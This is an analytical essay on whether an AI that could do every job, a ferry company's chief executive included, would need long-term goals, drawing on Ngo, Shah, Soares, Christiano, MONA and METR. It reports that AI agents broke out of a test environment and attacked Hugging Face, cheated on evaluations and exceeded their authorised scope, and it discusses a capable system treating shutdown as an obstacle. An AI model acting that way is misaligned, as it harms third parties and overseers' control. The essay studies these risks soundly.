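In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement included no criteria for the panel to apply, so the experts' choice of definition could have determined whether a system needed goals, or even autonomy, to qualify. The contract's AGI clause ended in April 2026, which removed the companies' most obvious commercial reason to agree on a test. By September 2026 Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was speaking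 of an "AGI era". That phrase sets no threshold for a system to meet, so people can accept it while disagreeing about whether any existing system could replace a lodging manager, and about whether a system that did so would have goals.

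## The chief executive's job: whether the longest-term work requires long-term goals

A definition of AGI that covers every job must include chief executives, whereas one that covers only most paid work can leave them out, because few people run companies. The chief executive's job is therefore the hardest case for anyone who thinks AI could do all jobs without pursuing long-term goals.

### What the job demands

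Suppose the chief executive of a ferry company is considering replacing its ageing diesel ships with electric ones, which would take three years to build and perhaps another twelve to pay for themselves. Nobody assigned her this question. She could have spent the year on ticket prices or a dispute with the harbour authority, and a large part of her job is deciding which of these problems somebody should work on. If she orders the ships and the harbour authority then refuses to install chargers, she has to revise or abandon the plan, and to choose sensibly she has to remember what she wanted the ships to achieve.

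She also chooses aims. The board may have told her only to make the company do well, so she has to decide whether that means more routes, less debt or buying a rival. An AI system in her place would have to choose aims too, but that alone wouldn't give it goals of its own, as long as it dropped the purchase if the board voted against it.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, distinguish this kind of work from most other skilled work by when people can judge the result. People can assess a bridge design or a piece of software as soon as they have it, but they can't assess a leader's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. AI developers train systems largely by scoring what they produce, so a score that arrives fifteen years after the decision is of little use to them.

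### Ngo's argument from generalisation

Ngo uses the chief executive as his example of a long-term job. He argues that an AI doing it would need both the capability and the motivation to choose actions by their consequences over years or decades. He doesn't expect developers to train AI on tasks that last that long, so long-term goals would come from generalisation rather than being directly selected for in training.

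Ngo suggests that an agent frames its goals in whatever concepts it has, so when those concepts extend to new situations, the goals do too. If developers always reward a system for gathering resources in a small simulation, it might learn the goal of amassing as many resources as possible in any environment. Systems that learned by competing with each other might keep trying to beat their rivals on a much larger scale. He also expects researchers to pursue this kind of generalisation deliberately, because some valuable jobs depend on it.

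He cites humans as a precedent. Evolution never selected people for caring what happens several centuries later, yet some people now spend their lives trying to influence events that far ahead. This shows that short-term selection can produce very long-term goals, although it is one case, and most people don't plan centuries ahead.

Goals may also generalise within limits. Ngo himself gives the example of wanting to put a cup on a table. Someone with this goal has a particular cup, a particular table and a normal range of actions in mind, and would give up if they had to achieve world peace first. He thinks a task like managing a particular factory could naturally come with similar limits, and he is unsure which kind of goal training would produce by default. An AI chief executive with a limited goal would still run the ferry company for years, but it wouldn't try to take over the harbour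 authority to get its chargers.

A consultant can have the capability to reason about long-term outcomes without the motivation to pursue them. She can tell the board how electric ferries will affect profits in fifteen years and have no further part in the decision. Somebody still has to turn down the cheaper diesel ships this year for the sake of those later profits, and keep turning them down. So something in the company has to steer towards the distant outcome. Ngo's argument establishes this, but it doesn't establish that the steering has to happen inside the AI model.

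### Five thousand company-years

Shah's argument starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. Training is divided into episodes, such as single games of chess, and Shah argued that we should expect the system to pursue rewards only within the current episode. For a chief executive, an episode would be a whole term in office. Developers would have to write a reward function for good management, let the system run companies in many different ways, and have it learn from the results.

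Suppose the system needs 1,000 trials and each lasts five years, so training takes 5,000 company-years. Running all the trials at once would take only five years, but the system couldn't use the results of one trial to do better in the next. Ten successive rounds of 100 companies would let it learn between rounds, but would take 50 years.

Luck also makes it hard to tell which strategies work. Suppose a good strategy raises a company's chance of surviving for five years from 50 to 55 per cent. A standard statistical test would need about 1,560 companies under each strategy to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two strategies would therefore take about 15,600 company-years. A simulated economy would be much faster, but the system would be learning to manage the simulation rather than a real company.

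Shah considered the possibility that a system that builds its own model of the world might learn from fragments of a chief executive's term and generalise to the whole. He called this view tenable, but in 2019 he didn't expect the approach to work, because he thought the system's model was unlikely to generalise well, even after further research. He concluded that an AI chief executive would probably come from a method other than ordinary reinforcement learning, and that this method might not produce a goal-directed system.

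The last step of Shah's argument is the weakest, since another method might equally well produce an agent with long-term goals. Ngo starts from much the same premise, that nobody will train AI on tasks this long, but still expects long-term goals. Shah's argument counts against direct reward for long-term success as a source of such goals, but it doesn't rule out generalisation.

His partial reply is that training would tend to weed out a system that looked beyond the end of its training episode, because it might spend the episode saving money for later and score worse than a system that cashed in. This argument applies only to a system that always looks far ahead. One that looks as far ahead as the situation allows would behave just like a short-sighted system on short tasks, so training on those tasks wouldn't weed it out.

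Later progress has made poor generalisation, one part of the 2019 argument, a much less convincing reason for doubt. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's AI systems can now carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and their success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across several levels of difficulty. Researchers keep giving these systems new problems, so the systems can't have rehearsed each one.

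But we can't tell from a success rate how long the training tasks were, and a five-year term contains about 1,250 working days, roughly 400 times the length of a three-day task. An AI system can also write and test a program faster than a person can, but if it ran a company it would still have to wait for shipyards, customers and courts. Nobody will run thousands of trial terms, but that is now a weaker reason to think an AI chief executive needs a wholly different kind of training. If practice on shorter tasks does produce one, its ability will have come by the route Ngo described. The research results can't settle whether a long-term motivation would come with that ability.

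### A person who sets each day's work

In Shah's arrangement, a person sets the work each morning and an AI system plans only until the evening. This is one way to get long-term results without a long-term planner. At the ferry company, the person might ask on Monday for a comparison of three shipyards' bids, on Tuesday for a letter to the harbour authority and on Wednesday for a scheme to retrain the engineers. The system could do each task better than any human. Three years later the electric ferries arrive, although the system never planned for them.

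Shah thought that very powerful planning was probably dangerous even over a single day. A cyberattack, for example, doesn't require a five-year plan. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) mentions a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and launched a cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face.

In this arrangement, the AI system does nearly all of the work measured by time, but the person still makes the decisions that made it a chief executive's job. If she spends ten minutes a day giving instructions and the system does ten hours' worth of work, her share is 10 minutes out of 610, or 1.6 per cent. Those ten minutes include her decisions to go electric, to fight the harbour authority instead of retreating, and to put shipyards ahead of ticket prices this week.

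The frequency of instruction supports the same conclusion. Aguilera Briones's remark about replacing workers suggested that a full replacement should need about as little direction as the worker did. A human chief executive might answer to a board that meets six times a year, while the AI system needs instructions on 250 working days, about forty times as often. The system would make an excellent chief of staff, but the person instructing it is still the chief executive, even if that person's working day is short. The arrangement could therefore satisfy a definition of AGI that requires doing most work, but not one that requires doing every job, because a person still does the chief executive's.

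The boundary can shift without anyone deciding to move it. Suppose the person starts asking the system each evening what it should do the next day, and always approves its answer. To find out who is directing the long-term work, we could replace her for six months with a simple program that approves every proposal. If the ferries still arrive and the charger dispute still gets resolved, the system was directing it. If she then returns and cancels the ferries, the system's response would show whether it had made them a goal of its own.

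Written notes can have the same effect as her habit. Suppose the system begins each morning by reading a file of plans that it updated the night before. Even if no session has goals that extend past the evening, the model and the file together may steer towards an outcome for years.

Shah accepted that once an AI system is much more intelligent than the person instructing it, it would probably be best to delegate most or all decisions to it. Competition also favors delegation, since a company whose system waits for instructions can lose to one whose system doesn't. This pressure is strong in share trading, where fractions of a second matter, but weaker for a company that orders ships once in a generation.

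Barak and Edelman think people could keep the top job for longer than this suggests. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers competing against a firm made up entirely of AI, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have a great advantage. They argue that business is chaotic, so beyond some point in the future even a brilliant planner predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. An AI chief executive might also pursue a strategy that has no short explanation, just as a chess program may sacrifice its queen based on an enormous tree of possible moves. The board would then have to trust the AI blindly, which Barak and Edelman don't expect sensible boards to do.

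Some of their evidence comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for future doctors, even though the executives earned three times as much. I don't think this shows much. Companies also choose leaders for their experience and contacts, and in the same data the average score rises with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations for firms with 10 to 24 employees, as one would expect if ability mattered more in the larger jobs. The argument is also about whether companies would gain by appointing an AI chief executive, which doesn't matter for a definition that asks only whether AI could do the job as well as a person.

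### Putting the long-term judgement into training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop a training method that resembles Shah's division of labour, and Shah is the paper's senior author. The person's judgement about the future moves from the daily instructions into training. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a system to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards,

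whereas their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

The overseer has to make the estimate without seeing how the action actually turned out.

Suppose that skipping engine maintenance would save the ferry company $5 million this quarter and cost it $2 million in each of the next eight, a net loss of $11 million. A system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would learn this by going through the eight bad quarters. A system that considered only the present quarter would skip the maintenance. With the new method, an overseer who expects breakdowns might deduct 14 from the score of 5, leaving −9, and the system would learn to maintain the engines without working for any later reward. If the overseer underestimated the damage and deducted only 3, the score would be +2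 and the system would learn to skip the maintenance.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore keeps the system from learning excellent strategies that nobody understands, as well as harmful ones. If Barak and Edelman are right that strategies nobody understands seldom help in the real world, a chief executive wouldn't lose much by going without the excellent ones.

This case is harder to classify than the daily instructions. After training, the system might run the company by itself and make decisions that serve outcomes years away. Farquhar and colleagues note that short-sighted training can still produce behaviour that works over long periods. Judged by its behaviour, such a system would be pursuing long-term goals. But training would have given it no reason to seek later rewards in ways the overseer couldn't follow, so it would be a less worrying agent than the one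 Ngo describes. The paper's experiments were far shorter than a chief executive's term, which leaves open whether an overseer could judge the executive's decisions well enough for the method to work.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's research department now resembles Shah's arrangement. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

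By mid-August the department was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labour, so agents accounted for about 76 per cent of the total, but they did much less of the deciding. OpenAI sorted their output using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases. The first, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources, so it is the closest to a chief executive's work. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. Measuring by text probably understates planning, because a decision to close a research programme can fit in one sentence while the code for a single experiment runs to thousands of lines. The result is still consistent with the company's statement that people set the direction.

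Over six months, humans also intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Kahn describes these as hours of agent time, but they are OpenAI's estimates of how long a person would need. These tasks are shorter than the multi-day ones in the definition of the intern, and OpenAI says that more complex tasks need more steering. An intervention could be anything from a brief clarification to a rescue, so the figure doesn't measure how much help the agents got. An AI program judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with unclear outcomes.

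As a rough comparison, suppose an AI chief executive did one such task each working day and needed one intervention in half of them. Over five years it would need 625 interventions, while a board that meets six times a year would meet 30 times.

OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and descriptions of it differ on who will decide what it works on. Kahn expects a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, while OpenAI describes one that works under human supervision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote about the same target a few months earlier in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its researchers. They also say that a key long-term role for people will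 be "deciding what is worth doing", and that they don't want to automate everything.

These descriptions are compatible if "deciding" happens at more than one level. A researcher can choose her own questions within a programme that somebody else decided to fund. A system that did the same would make more of the decisions than the intern does, but people would still choose between programmes. However, Altman and Pachocki are describing the future they prefer, which isn't evidence that AI will be unable to make the larger choices.

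### Where the long-term goal has to be

Whatever runs a company has to pursue long-term goals. In Shah's arrangement, the person and the AI system run it together, and the system can manage with task-level goals because the person keeps the ferry company's purpose in mind. If the definition requires AI to do every job, AI must also do the person's ten minutes of work. The AI system as a whole, including its notes and the software around the model, then has to steer towards outcomes over years, though the model inside it might still plan for only one day at a time.

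The system can do all of this without having goals of its own. Shah describes an assistant that pursues his current goal and switches when he does. He hesitates to call it goal-directed, because it would lack some of the usual instrumental subgoals, such as protecting its original goal from change. A board would want this behavior from an AI chief executive, which should work on the electric ferries for fifteen years if necessary but stop as soon as the board votes to cancel them.

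## Novels and engineering projects: Soares's argument that doing long tasks is a form of wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that being able to carry out long tasks is more or less the same thing as wanting something. On that view, an AI chief executive that kept the ferry project on course for fifteen years would in some sense want something, even if it stopped promptly when the board voted to cancel. Soares was replying to people who saw that language models didn't behave much like agents and wondered when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. He answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, and that he expected them to get better at long tasks and become more like agents together. If he is right, an AGI that can do every job would want things in some sense, because many jobs contain long tasks.

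### From obstacles to wants

Soares's examples of long tasks were a large engineering project of a new kind and a long book series with a lot of foreshadowing. Engineers building a new type of bridge may find in the second year that the riverbed is softer than they expected from the survey. A novelist who hints in book one that the butler is a prince has to keep the butler alive until he can inherit in book five.

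A system wants an outcome, in what Soares calls the behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares makes no claim about what such a machine would feel or how it would work inside, so his view is close to Dennett's.

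Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. A chess program steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, and Soares accepts that as a limited form of wanting. One critic replied that if somebody tips over the board, the program does nothing, because it has no model of the room where the game is taking place. So a system may be very persistent against one kind of obstacle but unable to respond to any other.

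Soares argues that long tasks require wanting because obstacles keep arising. Suppose a project meets ten obstacles, any one of which will end it unless the system gets back on course. A system that recovers 95 per cent of the time will finish the project with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the project meets 120 obstacles, the same system will finish it about 0.2 per cent of the time. To have an even chance, it would need to recover 99.4 per cent of the time. Real obstacles aren't independent and most aren't fatal, but the calculation shows why a tendency to drift towards something else can ruin a long task even if it does little harm on a short one.

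Soares had argued in an earlier discussion that a system can't practically avoid this steering by writing a complete plan at the start and then following it. A plan for 30 experiments with two possible results each has 2³⁰ branches, which is more than a billion, and each surprising result may require new scientific ideas before anyone can choose the next experiment. It takes far less work to do the experiments and keep choosing what to do next based on the results that actually occur. A chess program likewise chooses its moves during the game rather than listing them all beforehand.

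Soares also gives the example of people who have hunted one kind of prey to extinction, who still want a good meal and find something else to eat. He expects AI systems to keep returning to a target in the same way, but he doesn't expect them to share our emotions.

Soares also claims, while admitting that he offers even less argument for it, that a system can pursue targets well enough to succeed in training without pursuing the ones its developers had in mind. Early humans, for example, behaved roughly as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but their descendants invented birth control. (A commenter doubted that this would have surprised an attentive observer, since an Egyptian medical papyrus from around 1850 BCE already contains contraceptive recipes.) Soares thinks that a very capable system with the wrong target would treat an attempt to shut it down as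 one more obstacle.

### Serving any goal and having none

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that Soares had overstated the link between doing long tasks and wanting things. He argued that an author can decide what will happen in the last book of a series, write it down, and then put hints about it in the first book, and that each of these steps is a short, ordinary task. He asked Soares to name a task that AI systems wouldn't be able to do until they wanted things. He suspected that Soares would still be making the same argument after AI had sped up research and development tenfold.

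The recipe works better for the novel than for the bridge. The novelist controls everything that happens in the book, so a note about the butler stays true until the novelist changes the story. The engineers' notes about the riverbed can turn out to be wrong, and then someone has to work out what the bridge is for and which parts of the plan still serve that purpose.

Christiano's main objection applies to both examples. A system might be very good at answering "which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X, because it would answer just as well about Y. The same model could help a brewery expand and help a temperance society close it, using the same skill at tracing consequences and taking its target from whoever was asking. Christiano added that arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to control what a system wants, or to test for it. He accused Soares of using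 "want" in two senses, a weak one to establish that capable systems have wants and a strong one to make those wants alarming.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described how such a system could do long tasks. Every hour, a person would rate an AI system's actions by how well they seemed to serve an objective six months away. The system might then learn to do what the rater approves of, without caring about the objective itself. The method that Farquhar and colleagues later tested uses a similar idea. Greenblatt compared the system to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting him, and observed that companies pursue distant aims without every part sharing them. Another commenter didn't think companies were a good example, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. People at every level of a company do seem to want things, though not always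 the company's distant aim.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, defended Soares by separating the question of whether capable systems want things from the question of whether people can see and control what they want. He said that a system that wants whatever people tell it to want would be very safe, but would still want something. The second question could be taken up once everyone agreed on the first. Kokotajlo thought that language models already wanted things to some degree when people ran them inside suitable software and gave them an aim. Christiano answered that if this was all Soares meant, it would be clearer to show people examples of language models achieving goals.

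Kokotajlo's defence works, but it supports only a modest conclusion for Soares. If "wanting" includes working towards whatever the user asks for, then a system that does long tasks will want things almost by definition. Wanting in this sense means pursuing long-term goals, which doesn't require the system to have goals of its own. One participant in the discussion observed that even people often drop their wants without trying to preserve them, as when someone opens a pie business while pies are profitable and closes it when they aren't.

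Soares's remark about shutdown is meant to close this gap. A system that can get round any obstacle can also get round the people supervising it. But a locksmith can open her neighbour's door, and we don't conclude that she will. To show that the system would evade its supervisors, Soares needs his further claim that training tends to produce targets which nobody intended and which stay fixed when people object, and the length of the tasks doesn't establish that claim.

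Christiano did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations may well come to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence and gave long tasks no special role.

### A prediction about novels

Another commenter asked Soares for predictions that could prove him wrong, and offered one. The commenter was 70 per cent confident that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be either people who didn't know which novel the AI had written, or language models that usually agreed with people on similar tasks. If this happened, the commenter was 85 per cent confident that an AI system about as tool-like as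 GPT-4 could do it. Together these figures imply about a 60 per cent chance that AI would write novels this good by the deadline without becoming noticeably more of an agent.

The bookshop contest could settle only half of the bet. The commenter admitted not knowing how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept. Someone else replied that defining it was almost the whole disagreement, and would take scientific progress that nobody had made yet. The commenter's fallback was to ask a random sample of AI researchers how much wanting they saw in the system. That would produce a number, but researchers who disagreed about the meaning of "want" would probably rate the same behaviour differently.

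One participant, siding with Soares, predicted that no AI system will reliably trade on its own behalf, rather than for its makers or another human organisation, until it clearly wants things. This prediction is easier to check, but it is fairly safe, since a trader with no wants would have no reason to prefer one deal to another.

### What METR's time horizons measure

AI systems have become much better at long tasks since 2023, which makes it possible to check at least part of Soares's expectation. The best-known measurements come from METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, however long the AI takes. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI system six times on every task, then fits a curve that relates the chance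 of success to the task's length. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the system's 50 per cent time horizon, the length at which it is as likely to succeed as to fail. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the system should complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. METR also reads an 80 per cent horizon off the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls this the more useful figure for deciding how much work to hand over without review, and it is always much shorter.

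| Model | Date | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures come from METR's January 2026 table. Two months later, METR corrected a mistake and lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. Metavert took the Claude Opus 4.5 figure from METR's data file in October, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 2.7 to 10.4 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

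METR published new results in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and puts the length of task GPT-6 Astra can complete at about a working week of human time, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. The times people would need for the new tasks are estimates. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, three days before the update (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), so the figure doesn't describe the company's newest model.

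If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew nearly 700-fold in three and a half years. Faisal puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier analysis, described the same pace, up from roughly threefold a year before 2024, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The November figures show no slowdown so far.

METR's measure fits Soares's argument fairly well in one respect, because a system has to keep returning to its target to succeed at a typical long task. Such a task is like repairing a complicated program in which each fix reveals a new fault, and the next step makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them among themselves.

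But Soares's test also requires many kinds of starting points and obstacles, and METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people it times are more like new hires who know nothing about the project. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score, and AI systems do worse on messier tasks.

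Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it failed mainly because it lost track of the aim, more of the tasks would probably have mixed results. It seems more likely that GPT-5 lacks particular skills. Longer horizons may therefore reflect wider knowledge as well as greater persistence, and we can't tell from the numbers how much each contributes.

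### Shorter horizons in real research

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. If the benchmark's task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, a system would need eight doublings, or less than two and a half years, to go from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take about 10,000 working hours, the length of a chief executive's five-year term. Naam disputes such forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier. He finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than these extrapolations predict.

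OpenAI's own figures support him. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. So the agents fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person a morning, while METR's tests put the length of task that one of OpenAI's models can handle at about a week. The two sets of tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

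The kind of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring can go on for days with little redirection, because the monitor mostly waits for something to go wrong. A commenter on Soares's argument had made a similar point about autopilots, which can now fly aircraft for longer and in more varied conditions than before, though nobody credits them with more wants. Soares's argument depends on how many different obstacles a task contains, and the task's length in hours is at best a rough guide to that.

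Naam's criticism concerns the size and speed of the change but doesn't alter its direction, since OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in about half a year. Faisal notes that the models METR tested still fell short of people on open-ended work that depends on judgement. A new kind of bridge, one of Soares's examples, would involve a lot of that work.

### Whether goal-like behaviour grew too

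Under Soares's definition, the longer horizons are themselves evidence of more wanting, because a system that gets past more obstacles on the way to a result meets the definition more fully. This makes it hard to refute his expectation that the two would increase together. Testing it requires measuring wanting separately from horizon length, so what AI systems did without being asked is more informative evidence.

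In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts, so the persistence that Soares describes had begun to interfere with the measurement of long tasks. One record rate doesn't establish a trend, though, because METR thinks the wording of its prompts can affect how often a model cheats, and a more capable model may simply find more faults to exploit.

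Evidence from OpenAI supports the same conclusion. In its August 2026 review of the July incident involving Hugging Face, METR judged that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Reuters wrote in September that the model hadn't reliably kept within its authorised scope in internal tests.

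In the first two cases, the systems were trying to succeed at an assigned task or test, sometimes by means that nobody had assigned. This is strong evidence that they pursue goals at the level of the task, and it counts against the view that they merely answer whatever question they receive. Similarly, an employee who forges a safety certificate to finish a building on time is pursuing the employer's goal. The forgery gives the employer good reason to be alarmed, even though the employee has no rival plan for the building.

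A less comfortable reading is that the systems were pursuing the score, and sought the assigned result only because that was the usual way to get it. Their target would then differ slightly from the intended one, as Soares expects. This reading fits Christiano's account at least as well, since he predicted that systems that earn high reward in many situations might come to want reward or something close to it. His explanation doesn't require the tasks to be long, so one could compare the two accounts by checking whether equally capable systems cheat more on long tasks than on short ones.

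Greenblatt's example of a harmless long-task system has become less representative of current systems. In 2023 he pointed out that people had designed the software that kept language models on course, and could read the models' intermediate aims in their written reasoning. He said this reassurance would fail if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning instead. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 to increased spending on reinforcement learning, so developers have at least moved towards the situation he excluded.

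Written reasoning still matters a great deal. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests on 43 benchmarks in which models had to answer without writing out any steps. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 were right about half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes, and this horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's software tasks, on which horizons are many hours long, but the gap is so large that a system's ability to stay on course for a week probably depends on its notes and repeated steps. Soares's behavioural test would then apply to the model and its notes together, as it would to the ferry company's AI system and its file of plans.

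None of these tests shows whether a system has goals of its own. To test that, somebody would have to cancel an assignment halfway through, as in the Lisbon example. Exceeding an authorised scope is a warning sign, but a system can do so because it is trying too hard to finish what its user asked for. A high score on long tasks doesn't answer the question either. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on difficult long tasks in September, but said it wasn't trying to assess the model's alignment, which includes whether the model pursues the aims people intend.

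## A system that imitates human workers

If AGI is defined as a system that can do all economically valuable jobs, one way to build it would be to record what people do at work and train a system to do the same. One copy could keep the books as the bookkeeper did, and another could mend roofs as the roofer did. Enough copies would cover every job without anyone having given any of them a goal.

The method is imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, the "expert". A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose an accounts clerk receives 1,000 invoices that match no order, queries 950 of them and pays the other 50 by mistake. Each demonstration pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that she took, and training adjusts the policy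 π to make

Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

as large as possible. For these invoices the best policy queries with probability 0.95 and pays with probability 0.05, so it copies her mistakes too. Whether the company loses money never enters the calculation. Reinforcement learning would use a score for results, but imitation learners have no access to one, as *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) points out.

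Shah gave imitation as his example of an agent that is not goal-directed, using "agent" for anything that acts on the world. A system that imitates a clerk queries an invoice because the clerk would have, regardless of what happens next. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. The first calculates the best move from the rules, and the second looks it up in a giant table. Both make the same moves, but only the first seems goal-directed. If somebody changed the rules so that three in a row lost, the first program could find new moves, while the second would keep completing rows.

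### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubted that a useful imitator could resemble the table. Suppose a system learns from years of recordings of a ferry company's operations manager handling storms, strikes and engine failures. Then volcanic ash closes the port for the first time. To do what she would have done, the system has to work out her aim, her options and which option would serve that aim best, just as she would have. Wei Dai saw no other way to predict a goal-directed person in a new situation, so the imitator seemingly has to become goal-directed too. He thought an imitator that couldn't handle new situations was more like a tool than an agent.

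The second possibility is a bigger problem under a job-based definition, because a system that stops coping whenever something new happens can't do the manager's job. Recordings also leave out much of what makes her good at it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) warns that demanding work may rely on intuition and planning that don't show clearly in people's actions. For example, the recordings might show that she rang the harbour master at 6.40 a.m., but not the four plans she had already rejected.

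Shah accepted that a copy of a human would be as goal-directed as the human. He thought this was enough for his claim, since humans are only partly goal-directed. But that matters less for jobs, because a copy of a chief executive that did the whole job would still have to steer the company for years. Wei Dai's objection therefore refutes the idea that imitation removes long-term goal pursuit, but it doesn't show that the copy's goals would differ from those of the person it copied.

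In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter defend that distinction. They argue that an imitator may well contain a routine for reasoning from ends to means, but that the routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects before it can produce a plan. Their example is a plan to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account, which produces no computers until something sends the emails. An AI worker would have an email account, so it could carry out the plan that the person it imitates would have followed. But training gives it no reason to carry out a different plan produced by the routine.

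They also answer the worry that an imitator might learn "pursue X as well as possible", because it is a simpler rule than "pursue X as a human would", and then seize every resource that could help with X. They reply that no human in the training data has ever behaved like that, and that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to notice the difference. One of Shah's commenters made the related point that a more capable imitator gets better at resembling the person as she was, rather than at achieving her aims as a more capable person would.

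These arguments concern very accurate imitators, and Cohen and Hutter offer no experiments. An accurate copy of a worker also may not be obedient, because workers have their own goals. An operations manager may protect her budget or quietly continue a project the board has cancelled, and an accurate copy would do the same. Another commenter asked whether people shouldn't worry about a network that mimicked Hitler. An employer who wanted a system without its own goals would have to choose the demonstrators carefully or leave out part of their behaviour.

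### When the person changes course

Shah then made his narrower claim about the assistant that switches goals when he does. He felt that it was really pursuing "whatever goal Rohin has", so it would lack some of the usual instrumental subgoals.

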